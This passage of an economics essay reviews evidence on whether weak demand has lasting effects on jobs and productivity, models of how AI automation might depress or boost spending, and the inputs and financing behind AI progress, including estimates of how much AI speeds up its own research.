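Higher interest rates could slow innovation by reducing sales or by making investors more cautious, and Ma and Zimmermann found signs of both. Research and patents fell most in industries whose sales depend heavily on the business cycle. Large listed companies also took out fewer patents, and since they usually have plenty of money, this suggests that they expected fewer customers. Young firms with nothing yet to sell lost funding too, which weak current sales can hardly explain.

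They inferred the effect on productivity from other researchers' estimates rather than measuring it. By those estimates, a 9 percent fall in the innovation index would leave output about 1 percent lower, and TFP about 0.5 percent lower, five years later. The fall in TFP would be large, equal to three-quarters of what Acemoglu estimates AI will add to TFP in ten years.

Jones's research equation gives a much smaller figure. Suppose technology normally improves by 1 percent a year and research effort drops by 3 percent for three years. Even if progress slows in full proportion to the lost effort, technology improves by 0.97 percent a year, and after three years its level is only about 0.09 percent lower. With a 9 percent drop, the loss is still less than 0.3 percent. Lost research is therefore unlikely to explain large productivity losses after a slump unless the cancelled projects were unusually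 valuable. Slower adoption of existing techniques is a more plausible explanation, because it affects every firm that could have used them.

Monetary policy may speed up or slow down the spread of major technologies without stopping it. Ma and Zimmermann note that electrification spread in the United States through the severe financial crises of 1893 and 1907, and computers spread through the inflation and high interest rates of the 1970s and 1980s.

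### Booms, exports and public spending

Most research on hysteresis concerns recessions, but demand-led growth theory also requires booms to have lasting benefits. Di Francesco and Carnevale (2025), in *Are Hysteresis Effects Nonlinear?*, used the demand disturbances that Furlanetto and colleagues had identified to estimate the effects of booms and slumps separately. Slumps had larger effects for the first two or three years. The effects of booms built up more slowly, but in the medium run booms raised output about as persistently as slumps lowered it.

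Booms mainly raised employment, by bringing people into the labour force and reducing long-term unemployment. Slumps reduced research spending and the capital stock for years, but booms did not raise either by a comparable amount. Productivity eventually fell after a slump, though Di Francesco and Carnevale could estimate this effect only very imprecisely. Cerra and colleagues suggest that keeping demand high in good times could bring permanent benefits. On this evidence, those benefits would be more jobs, while faster innovation is much less certain.

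Girardi, Paternesi Meloni and Stirati (2018), in *Persistent Effects of Autonomous Demand Expansions*, identified 94 expansions in 34 countries between 1960 and 2015. These were years in which the sum of exports and government spending other than interest payments grew unusually fast, on average 5 percentage points faster than in comparable countries. Ten years later GDP was about 3 percent higher than in those countries, and the gap showed no sign of closing. Inflation rose only slightly and briefly. Employment, labour force participation and the capital stock stayed higher. Productivity also rose for years, but the evidence that the gain was permanent was mixed.

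Booming countries may already have been doing well. In the unadjusted data, expansions tended to happen in countries with faster productivity growth, lower unemployment and less public debt. Nearly all these differences vanished once Girardi and colleagues compared each country with its own average and with other countries in the same year. The main exception was that a country's currency had tended to fall in real terms before an expansion, which would help its exporters without improving their technology.

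Exports remain a difficulty. They grew 8.4 points faster than usual in these expansions, while government investment grew 3.7 points faster and current government spending only 1.4. Firms that develop a better car will export more cars and later become more productive, and this may not be predictable from their past productivity. If the extra exports continue, they can also keep GDP higher through demand alone, without raising potential output. The low inflation suggests that supply grew along with demand, but inflation may also have stayed low because the countries had idle workers when the boom began.

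Economists can sometimes compare different uses of government spending. Di Francesco and Carnevale's review covers Juan Antolin-Diaz and Paolo Surico's 2025 study of US government spending and Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens's 2023 study of public research. Together, these studies show that government spending raises output, innovation and productivity in the medium run, particularly when much of it goes to research.

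That pattern supports the research-driven account at least as much as the demand-led one. A government that pays for laboratories adds to total spending, but it also buys new knowledge directly. If only total sales mattered, an extra billion spent on pensions should raise productivity about as much as an extra billion spent on research. The greater effect of research suggests that what the government buys matters as well as how much it spends. Public research can still connect demand and technology in practice, because governments decide how much of it to fund.

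### Why the results differ

The studies disagree most about whether the lasting damage is to jobs or to productivity.

| Study | Source of the change in demand | Lasting effect on work | Lasting effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furlanetto and colleagues | US disturbances that move output and prices together | Employment falls | Almost none on output per worker; TFP falls late |
| Fazzari and González | Every disturbance in a model of the US economy | Labour supply responds | Large |
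| Jordà and colleagues | Interest rate rises that came from abroad | Hours recover | TFP stays lower for twelve years |
| Ma and Zimmermann | US interest rate changes | Not measured | Innovation falls; TFP loss inferred |
| Girardi and colleagues | Surges in exports and public spending | Employment rises | Rises; permanence uncertain |

The estimates differ partly because each study identifies changes in demand differently. Furlanetto and colleagues use a price test, which can go wrong if firms hear of a promising invention and start building before it makes them more productive. Output and prices would then rise together, although technology was the cause. This mistake would make demand seem to raise productivity, so it cannot explain why they found almost no effect. Fazzari and González attribute all movements to demand, which pushes their estimate up. Jordà and colleagues use interest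 rate rises imported from abroad. This method depends least on assumptions about how the home economy works, so their TFP result probably deserves the most weight.

The studies also differ in how well they can measure long-run effects. If a firm cancels a research project in a recession, productivity may not suffer until five or eight years later. Furlanetto and colleagues had 37 years of data, or fewer than four separate decades, and their main model predicts each quarter from only the previous three. Its ten-year results therefore extrapolate from short-run patterns. Jordà and colleagues estimated the effect at each time horizon directly, using over a century of data from many countries. When they extended several recent studies of interest rates in the United States and Britain to eight years, they also found lasting effects.

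Results also depend on how researchers measure productivity. Output per worker can hold steady while TFP falls, so studies using the two measures can reach different conclusions about the same recession and both be right.

The kind of spending also affects the result. A fall in house building puts many construction workers out of a job, which raises average productivity because productivity in construction is low. Ilzetzki found that a rise in wartime aircraft orders pushed factories at full capacity towards better methods. Demand may therefore have no single effect on productivity that these studies could agree on.

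### How strong each link is

Demand has lasting effects on employment. Furlanetto and colleagues, Di Francesco and Carnevale, and Girardi and colleagues all found them. When Furlanetto and colleagues extended their data back to 1949, the lasting effect on output shrank, but the effect on employment remained fairly large. Jordà and colleagues did not find a lasting effect on employment, but their data include many economies with labour markets very different from today's.

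The effect on research spending is also well supported. Studies using different methods and measures find that research falls when interest rates rise and when demand drops. The evidence is less consistent on whether booms raise research as much as slumps reduce it. Ma and Zimmermann found that interest rate rises and cuts had roughly equal and opposite effects, but Di Francesco and Carnevale found that research responded mainly to slumps.

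Demand probably affects the level of productivity for a decade or more, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The TFP losses that Jordà and colleagues found are the best evidence for this, and Anzoategui and colleagues' study of technology adoption provides a plausible mechanism. The strongest evidence against it comes from Furlanetto and colleagues, who found that changes in demand had almost no lasting effect on output per worker in US data from 1983 to 2019.

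The evidence for a permanent effect on productivity growth is much weaker. Economists call this effect "super-hysteresis", a term from Laurence Ball's 2014 work. Blanchard and two co-authors studied 22 recessions that governments or central banks deliberately caused to reduce inflation. According to Furlanetto and colleagues, almost two-thirds of these recessions were associated with permanently lower output, and in a significant fraction of those, output growth fell too. Li and Mendieta-Muñoz (2024) found that recessions have reduced the growth of US potential output since the early 1970s. Both results concern output, so they do not separate slower productivity growth from slower growth in the workforce.

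Even with good data on productivity, settling the matter would take decades. If a slump leaves productivity 5 percent lower after ten years than it would have been, growth is about half a percentage point a year lower during those years. An economist with only ten years of data could not tell whether the slower growth was permanent. The United States had about eleven years between the 2008 crisis and the pandemic.

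## What AI does to growth if spending can fall short

Most AI forecasts assume that people will buy whatever the economy can produce. Post-Keynesian economists believe spending can fall short for years. If they are right, a forecaster could predict the technology perfectly and still be badly wrong about growth and jobs, as Fazzari's model shows.

### An AI shock in Fazzari's model

In the model, unemployment settles at the rate that makes supply grow as fast as demand. AI enters through φ0, the part of productivity growth that does not depend on unemployment. If AI raises φ0 by one percentage point while demand keeps growing at 2 percent a year, firms need fewer workers to meet the same demand, so unemployment rises. Higher unemployment slows labour force and productivity growth, and it stops rising once these effects have reduced supply growth by one percentage point.

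Fazzari concludes that such a shock raises unemployment and leaves output growth unchanged. He gives no figures for it, but they can be derived from his estimates of how supply responds to demand. An extra percentage point of unemployment lowers supply growth by 1.4 percentage points, about two-thirds of it through productivity. The table applies these estimates to an economy that starts with 6 percent unemployment, with an invented split between productivity and labour supply.

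| Percent | Before AI | AI, same demand growth | AI, demand grows one point faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Productivity growth | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Labour supply growth | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unemployment rate | 6.0 | 6.7 | 6.0 |

Without extra demand, unemployment rises by 0.7 points and measured productivity growth by only a third of a point. An economist might conclude from these figures that AI had disappointed, even though the technology had delivered the full point. The unemployment rate also understates the loss of jobs. After ten years, employment would be nearly 4 percent lower than without AI, mostly because the labour force would be smaller.

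Most forecasts describe a gain that ends once firms have adopted the technology. If the extra point of productivity growth lasts for ten years and demand never speeds up, unemployment eventually returns to 6 percent. Workers end up about 3 percent more productive than they would have been without AI, although AI could have made them about 10 percent more productive. The labour force is about 3 percent smaller than it would have been, and output is the same.

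Smaller shocks have proportionally smaller effects. The OECD's latest estimate is that AI will add 0.2 to 0.6 points to productivity growth a year. That would raise unemployment by 0.1 to 0.4 points, which would be hard to notice among ordinary fluctuations in the labour market.

The result also depends on how strongly supply responds to unemployment, and the evidence suggests that Fazzari's estimate is too high. With a weaker response, unemployment has to rise further after the AI shock before supply slows enough. If unemployment affected only the labour force and not productivity, the same one-point shock would raise unemployment by about 2 points. This assumption may be closer to the truth for AI, since a firm that can replace an expensive employee with cheap software is unlikely to keep the job just because applicants are easier to find.

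Fazzari explains in a footnote that this result follows from an assumption of his simple model, that technology has no independent effect on output. He suggests research on other links between technology, employment and income distribution. In practice, AI could raise demand if companies borrow to build data centres or if new products lead people to save less. It could also lower demand by moving income from people who spend most of it to people who save more.

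### Automation that reduces spending

Luca Fornaro, who helped to develop the stagnation trap model, and Martin Wolf study that last possibility in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (2026). Like Acemoglu, they divide production into tasks, and AI increases the share that machines can do. In the model, the share of tasks that machines do is also the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. In their numerical example, it rises from 40 to 43 percent over a few years, so the labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent. They choose the productivity of machines so that potential output eventually rises by 10 percent, a figure between Acemoglu's estimate and the optimistic ones.

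Workers make up 90 percent of the population and spend everything they earn. The other 10 percent own the machines, and they save a larger share of their income as they get richer because they value wealth for its own sake. Wages adjust slowly, so people can be out of work against their will.

Suppose the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) where it was. Workers spend all their wages, so firms get back as sales what they pay in wages. The rest of their sales has to come from what owners consume and invest, which is 40 if output is 100. AI doesn't change that amount in this model. Owners' consumption depends on their wealth, which stays the same. Automation makes new machines more useful, but weak sales make them less worth buying, and the two effects on investment cancel out. With wages down to 57 percent of output, the 40 that owners spend has to make up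 the other 43 percent, so output falls to 40/0.43, or about 93.

The table compares this slump with what eventually happens if the central bank keeps everyone employed. The income and employment figures follow from Fornaro and Wolf's equations and parameters.

| | Before AI | Interest rate held fixed | Full employment maintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |
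| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| Employment | 100 | 87 | 100 |

In the slump, output is lower and workers receive a smaller share of it. Output per worker rises by about 7 percent, so productivity would look strong even as 13 percent of jobs disappeared. In Fazzari's model, by contrast, the same weak output comes with weak productivity.

Fornaro and Wolf call this a paradox of productivity. Each firm automates to cut costs and win customers, but ignores how its lower wage bill affects other firms' sales. A firm that cuts its costs by 5 percent sells less than before because total spending has dropped by 7 percent.

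No central bank would hold interest rates steady while 13 percent of jobs disappeared, and Fornaro and Wolf use the case only to show what happens without a response. The size of the slump also depends on how far the labour share falls. Fornaro and Wolf cite an estimate by Acemoglu in which AI raises capital's share by only 0.3 percentage points and output by about 1 percent. By the same formula, output would then fall by 0.7 percent, which a central bank could easily offset.

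### Two difficulties for central banks

If the central bank does maintain full employment, the same technology brings a boom. Firms invest heavily to make use of automation, and output rises gradually as they install the equipment. Workers' consumption drops at first, because they receive a smaller share of an economy that has barely grown. It later rises above its old level as output grows.

The boom begins with inflation because AI reduces firms' need for workers before much new equipment is in place. In the example, real wages have to fall by about 2 percent in the first year to keep everyone employed. Employers rarely cut wages in money terms, so prices have to rise instead. Later, as more equipment makes workers more productive, inflation falls slightly below target. Many economists instead expect AI to push prices down by making production cheaper. Fornaro and Wolf name Kevin Warsh,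 whom they describe as possibly the next chairman of the Federal Reserve, as one of them.

A central bank that refuses to accept the early inflation has to raise interest rates and put people out of work. This conflict between inflation and employment is worst when AI replaces people without making production much cheaper, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technology. For example, a company might replace its telephone staff with a chatbot that is only slightly less expensive. The result can be fast productivity growth, high inflation and a weak labour market, an unusual combination that could easily lead a central bank to choose the wrong policy.

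The other difficulty comes when the investment boom ends. While firms are investing heavily, the interest rate consistent with full employment rises. Afterwards, weak consumption by workers pulls that rate below its starting level, perhaps below zero. If so, the central bank can't cut far enough, output and employment fall short, and firms invest less because they expect poor sales.

This trap depends heavily on the starting point. In the version of the example that produces it, the real interest rate on safe bonds begins at only 0.5 percent, and the central bank can't push it below zero. In practice, a central bank that keeps inflation at 2 percent can reach a real rate of about −2 percent by cutting its main rate to zero. That gives it far more room to cut than the central bank in the example, so it could avoid the trap unless the labour share fell by much more than three points.

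Fornaro and Wolf suggest that governments could help by subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour. If the state pays part of the wage bill, firms' costs fall, which reduces inflation, and workers have more to spend, which supports sales. In the model, a tax on owners funds the subsidy. At full employment, the subsidy lowers investment because workers' higher spending leaves less room for it, but in a slump it raises investment by giving firms more customers.

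They do not claim that a slump is the most likely outcome, and they note that AI could raise demand if people expect it to speed up growth. As in the stagnation trap model, interest rate cuts work until rates reach the lower bound, and on this point they differ from Fazzari. Their model is closer to Solow's on the source of technology, because the share of tasks that machines can do rises for reasons outside the model. Demand affects only how much equipment firms buy to automate those tasks.

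### Inventions that never reach the market

An earlier model gives demand a larger part in technological progress. Gries and Naudé (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity*, start from Romer's theory, in which growth comes from new kinds of goods, but drop its assumption that firms can sell everything they make. They argue that a lack of demand can hold back growth even when wages and prices adjust. In their model, this happens if AI is a close substitute for workers, so that labour's share of income falls, and those who gain instead, such as technology companies and investors, spend too little of their gains to buy the extra output.

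The number of inventions is given from outside the model, but entrepreneurs have to find buyers for them. The number that reach the market each year is

new products = (demand for such products)^γ × (new inventions)^(1−γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much market opportunities matter. If γ is 0.5 and demand is 20 percent lower, about 11 percent fewer new products succeed, even though laboratories invent as much as before. Invention is exogenous here, and its commercial use is endogenous, which fits the evidence that demand matters more for adopting techniques than for discovering them.

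Gries and Naudé wanted to explain why wages and productivity were growing so slowly in the 2010s, when AI was advancing and unemployment was low. That period is a weak test of their theory because firms had barely begun to use AI in 2018. In their own survey of the literature, they found that AI had not yet caused large job losses or productivity gains and was unlikely to be responsible for rising inequality. The mechanism may matter more once firms are using AI.

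### Owners who have enough

Alex Imas (2026), in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, asks whether a shortfall in spending could shrink the economy. He uses a parable suggested by Tom Cunningham, in which an island has 100 workers, who spend all their wages on fish and coconuts, and 10 owners of nets and ladders, who each want only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and may be better off, because fish is cheaper. When machines take over the groves as well, the workers earn nothing. The owners still want only 200 items a day, so the machines stand mostly idle, although they could produce 10,000.

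Imas turns this into a small model in which output depends entirely on spending. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, and owners spend 20 cents. When the labour share is 60 percent, people on average spend 62 cents of an extra dollar. They also spend 38 regardless of income, so output is 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100. If AI cuts the labour share to 5 percent, that average falls to 23.5 cents. Lower prices raise the fixed part of spending to 40, so output is 40/(1 − 0.235), or 52. GDP therefore falls by 48 percent even though the economy's capacity rises sharply.

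He thinks growth will probably not turn negative, because automation is likely to be gradual, governments would respond, and rich people keep finding new things to want, such as air conditioning and international travel. He does expect weak demand to hold growth down. He also notes that people could be much worse off even if GDP kept rising.

Imas's arithmetic is less reassuring than the conclusion he draws from it. If lower prices raise the fixed part of spending from 38 to only 40, output falls as soon as the labour share drops below about 57 percent, so output can fall without a collapse in the labour share. The stronger reason to doubt that output would fall is that this version has no investment, so money that owners save disappears from the economy. Imas adds investment in a second version, where output falls to about 37 because interest rates cannot drop far enough for firms to invest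 all the extra savings. To prevent the fall, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent.

In Restrepo's (2025) standard supply-side model, the distribution of income changes as drastically as it does on Imas's island. AI eventually does all the work that growth requires, and the labour share goes to zero, yet output keeps growing as computing capacity expands. Almost all income ends up with the owners of machines in both cases, but in Restrepo's economy the income they don't consume pays for more machines.

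Output can also fall because people save too little. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, in which durable software reduces the demand for new programmers. Young people earn less, so they save less, and the economy's stock of equipment gradually shrinks. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and later falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. With a higher saving rate, the same technology makes people permanently better off.

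A shortage of customers calls for giving money to people who will spend it, while a shortage of saving calls for giving it to people who will invest it. Imas suggests a publicly owned investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen, like Alaska's. The dividends would support spending while the fund's capital stayed invested. He would not let people sell their stakes, because some would then end up with neither wages nor capital.

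### The Citrini scenario and Citadel's reply

In February 2026, this debate reached financial markets. CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is an essay written as an investment memo from June 2028. In its scenario, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI. The workers buy less, so other companies' sales fall, and those companies cut costs by laying off more people and buying more AI. By 2028, US unemployment is 10.2 percent and the labour share has fallen from 56 to 46 percent. Loans to software companies go bad, and lenders begin to worry about mortgages held by people who used to earn high salaries.

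The essay calls itself "a scenario, not a prediction". It still held Wall Street's attention for a week, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

In one of the essay's examples, a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Workers lose $30 million. Half of that becomes revenue for AI suppliers, and the other half becomes profit if the company's sales hold up. Total spending falls only if the suppliers and shareholders spend less of the $30 million than the workers would have. CitriniResearch assumes they will spend less, but AI suppliers use much of their revenue to buy chips, electricity and construction, and that spending is income for other people.

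The scenario also conflicts with Fornaro and Wolf's model over who the workers are. In the scenario, the displaced workers are high earners, and CitriniResearch says the top 10 percent of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the richest 10 percent own the machines, gain from AI and spend little of any extra income. Both descriptions are partly true, since many well-paid people also own shares. If AI mainly replaced people who saved a good part of their salaries, moving their income to shareholders would reduce spending by less than the model implies.

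The trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply two days after the essay, written by Frank Flight. Citadel Securities' *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) lists five conditions for a lasting collapse in demand:

- adoption of AI speeds up sharply
- AI replaces nearly all human labour
- governments do not respond with taxes or spending
- investment absorbs almost none of the extra profits
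- computing capacity expands without limit

Flight thinks this combination very unlikely. Daily use of AI at work was not accelerating in survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If companies tried to automate much more office work, they would drive up the price of computing until people became cheaper again for some tasks. He also notes that Keynes predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would lead to a 15-hour working week, but people mostly chose to consume more.

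He also objects on accounting grounds to CitriniResearch's phrase "Ghost GDP", which means output that appears in the statistics but never reaches the consumer economy. All output in the national accounts is either bought or added to stocks, so output cannot keep surging while spending on it collapses. This is a good objection to the phrase, but it doesn't rule out a slump. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, output itself falls, and the accounts balance at the lower level.

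Flight's conditions are stricter than necessary for a downturn milder than a collapse. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, output falls 7 percent when the labour share drops by three percentage points, which is far short of replacing all workers. But two of the conditions, whether investment absorbs the extra profits and whether governments respond, matter in every model of this kind.

### White and Storm

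In *The economic problem AI can't solve on its own*, Graham White, a heterodox economist at the University of Sydney, doubts that private spending can solve the problem. He argues that consumption depends on how much of the gain goes to wages. Investment cannot start the process, because firms install new capacity only when they expect demand to grow. Countries also cannot all export more than they import, so White concludes that this leaves government spending as the remaining source of demand.

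The weakest step in White's argument concerns investment. Technology companies are building data centres for customers they expect but do not yet have, which shows that a new technology can raise investment before sales grow. White says economists have not settled whether innovation speeds up investment in general. His argument is stronger for the years after a building boom, when companies need customers to justify another.

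Servaas Storm, of Delft University of Technology, also criticises mainstream economics but makes a different case against the AI boom. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, argues that AI is a financial bubble and that its productivity gains will be small, because people have to check its output and fix its mistakes. He expects AI to create new supervisory tasks and change jobs without destroying most of them. He asks who would buy the output if machines replaced office workers, which he calls "the Karl Marx question". But he doesn't expect machines to replace them, so his paper does little to support the theory that automation reduces spending. If he is right, the danger to demand comes from investors cutting back when the bubble bursts.

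Later evidence has weakened one of the two parts of Storm's case, his claims about what AI can do. He wrote in April 2026 that language models cannot reason, and cited a test of freelance work in which the best system completed only 2.5 percent of the projects. Since then, AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics with computer-checked proofs, and they now handle day-long software jobs.

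Storm's evidence on economic effects has held up better. He cites a survey of 6,000 firms in four countries in which about 80 percent reported no measurable effect of AI on employment or productivity over three years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) still described the effects on the labour market as "relatively muted", even though measured use had grown rapidly. It adds that this could mean either that AI's economic effects will stay small or that the country is at the very beginning of a much larger change. Storm's pessimism about the technology favours the first explanation, but AI's progress since April makes that less safe to assume.

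### What could keep spending up

Critics of the demand argument reply that spending adjusts in several ways, and some of these are more dependable than others.

New investment is the most immediate replacement for lost consumption. It supplies the early part of Fornaro and Wolf's boom, and it would make up the shortfall in spending on Imas's island if the owners had anything worth building. But it can replace consumption only as long as companies keep finding profitable projects. A data centre eventually has to sell its services to someone, even if the buyers are other companies making machines. In Restrepo's economy this can continue forever, while in Fornaro and Wolf's example investment fades after some years and no longer makes up for weak consumption.

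Cheaper goods also help, since a person whose wage stays the same can buy about 5 percent more when prices fall by 5 percent. In the slump that Fornaro and Wolf describe, people who keep their jobs earn slightly higher real wages, but this doesn't make up for the 13 percent who lose theirs. Lower prices also add little to demand if the people who benefit already have most of what they want. Keynes's failed prediction about working hours is good evidence against satiation in general, though it comes from a century in which most of the gains reached workers as wages.

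Fiscal policy is the most reliable remedy for a shortfall in spending, because a government can give money directly to people who will spend it. But there are political and administrative difficulties. CitriniResearch points out that governments rely heavily on taxes on wages, so revenue falls just when more people need support. In its scenario, US federal revenue is 12 percent below forecast while Congress argues. A government could tax profits or borrow instead, and in a deep slump the extra borrowing would not push up interest rates much. Whether it would act in time depends on politics, which growth models don't cover.

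### Policy and distribution as part of the forecast

On the demand-led view, a forecast of AI's effect on growth must also predict who will receive the income and how governments and central banks will respond. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, the same technology leaves output 7 percent lower or 10 percent higher, depending only on monetary policy. That 17-point difference is larger than the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's.

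The best recent scenarios still leave out the feedback in which job losses reduce demand and cause more job losses. Korinek and colleagues model three paths to 2030, in which GDP ends up 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than without AI, and they say their model cannot produce this feedback. The omission probably matters little in the modest case. In the extreme case, almost a fifth of cognitive workers have no job by 2030, and the labour share drops by 15 percentage points to 45 percent. Fornaro and Wolf intended their formula for much smaller changes, but applied to this fall in the labour share, it implies that output would be 27 percent lower than before if interest rates did not move.

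Policymakers would certainly respond, so neither number is a sensible forecast by itself. A forecaster who takes demand seriously has to state how much inflation the central bank will tolerate while real wages fall, how far it can cut interest rates afterwards, and whether the government will tax profits to replace lost wages. Two countries with the same AI systems could differ on these points and so grow at different rates.

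## What drives AI progress itself, and what the 2026 figures show

AI is a good case for testing these theories because its inputs are fairly easy to measure. A model improves when its developers train it with more computing power or use better algorithms, the methods for building and training it. Researchers develop these algorithms, and they also need computing power to run experiments that test their ideas.

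### Computing power, researchers and algorithms

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, describe AI research with an equation much like Solow's:

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

Here Y is the output of research, such as papers or patents, K is computing power, L is the number of people in relevant jobs, and A is a constant apart from random variation. The exponent on L is 0.8 because American research organisations spend about 80 percent of the value they add on staff. This relies on the assumption, also made by Solow, that competitive markets pay each input what it contributes. The exponents were not chosen to fit the record of AI progress.

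Computing power doubles about every two years, while papers and patents double about every ten. Because computing power has a weight of 0.2, doubling it raises output by only about 15 percent, so it takes five doublings, or ten years, to double output. Researchers have the larger weight, but computing power has grown so much faster that it accounts for most of the growth in output.

AI's scores on standard tests improved more quickly, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI has taken a growing share of all computing. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. Over the same period, the computing power used to train leading models doubled about every six months. If computing power has a weight of 0.2, that growth alone would double output every 2.5 years, close to the rate on the tests.

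Their equation has no separate term for algorithms. Ho and colleagues (2025) measure algorithmic progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by putting many tests on one scale to compare models that never took the same test. They then estimate how much of the improvement came from extra training and how much from better software. According to Epoch AI, the research group that published the work, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year.

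A sixfold yearly gain from algorithms is about 2.6 doublings. If the computing power behind each leading model also doubles twice a year, algorithms account for 2.6 of 4.6 doublings, or 56 percent of progress. If it doubles every ten months, as it did for the largest models after 2015, the algorithms' share is 68 percent. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60 to 80 percent.

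*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also attributes the larger part of AI progress to algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate the computing power used to train recent models by more than they do for older ones, algorithms have improved even faster than sixfold a year. Yet Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with the larger role for algorithms, because laboratories use a great deal of computing power on experiments that never become products.

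### How much AI speeds up its own development

AI systems now do some of the research too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much this helps. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central conclusions.

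METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of it.

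Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this leaves out the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of it, so that it can test their extra ideas without delay. In Tadepalli's model, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, where labour includes the work that AI does. Doubling the pace through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour, but if the company also doubles its computing power, twice as much labour is enough. Labour then accounts for 55 percent of the speed-up, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half.

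The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If AI made the extra computing power worth buying, then AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. But Anthropic still had to pay for the computers, so this part of the feedback depends on money.

The distinction matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI and not to more computing power or other inputs. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. A few days later, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

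The essay that guesses 60 to 80 percent for algorithms estimates that when engineers work 1.6 times as fast, AI progress speeds up only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because engineering is just one part of research and experiments still take computing power. Whether the feedback could eventually sustain explosive growth depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is hard to judge from a single year of faster progress.

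### Who pays for it

AI companies buy all these inputs with revenue, investors' money and loans. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. Growth this fast makes it easier to justify buying computers for future customers.

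Much of the spending still depends on borrowing against future sales. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. Each company's sales then depend partly on the other's optimism, so trouble at one can quickly spread to the other.

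Investors can be wrong about future sales for a long time, and a company will continue its research as long as it expects customers, even if they never come. Meta, for example, spent $80 billion on its virtual world, the "metaverse", before largely giving up on it (Krugman 2026, *AI Versus Everything Else*).

### If expected sales fell

Growth in computing power would slow first, because chips lose their value quickly and companies have to keep buying new ones. According to Trammell and Korinek, Nvidia's installed capacity doubles every ten months, which is growth of about 130 percent a year. If a quarter of existing capacity drops out of use each year, and companies bought half as much computing power as the year before, total capacity would grow by only about 9 percent. If they bought the same amount, it would grow by 42 percent.

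Researchers would be affected more slowly. Firms can keep their best people through a year or two of poor sales, and those who leave take their knowledge to other employers. Young companies with little revenue are more exposed, since venture capital fell more than the other measures in Ma and Zimmermann's study after interest rates rose.

Known algorithms would remain available, but finding new ones would take longer. If a laboratory halved the computing power it uses for experiments and kept all its researchers, software progress would slow by 27 percent with Tadepalli's weight of 0.45, or by 13 percent with Douglas and Verstyuk's weight of 0.2, which comes from research organisations in general.

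Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, expect a much larger effect. In their model, spending on computing also produces better algorithms, so growth in AI's abilities is proportional to growth in computing power. If computing power grew half as fast, the length of software task that AI can handle would double every fourteen months instead of every seven. These estimates are easier to reconcile if ideas keep getting harder to find, as in Jones's equation, because a single cut in resources then does less harm than permanently ending their growth.

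Their evidence for strict proportionality is weak. AI's abilities and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so anything else that grew steadily would fit equally well. METR also found that Anthropic's progress sped up in 2026 without faster growth in training compute, which counts against proportionality, though compute for experiments may have started growing faster.

Some AI progress would continue even if spending stopped growing. Douglas and Verstyuk found that American computing power grew almost entirely because prices fell, while spending grew only modestly. A company that spent the same amount every year could still buy more computing power. But in the long run, the price of computing also depends on sales, because chip makers fund their research by selling chips. Existing AI systems could keep helping researchers as long as someone paid for the electricity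 and kept the computers running.

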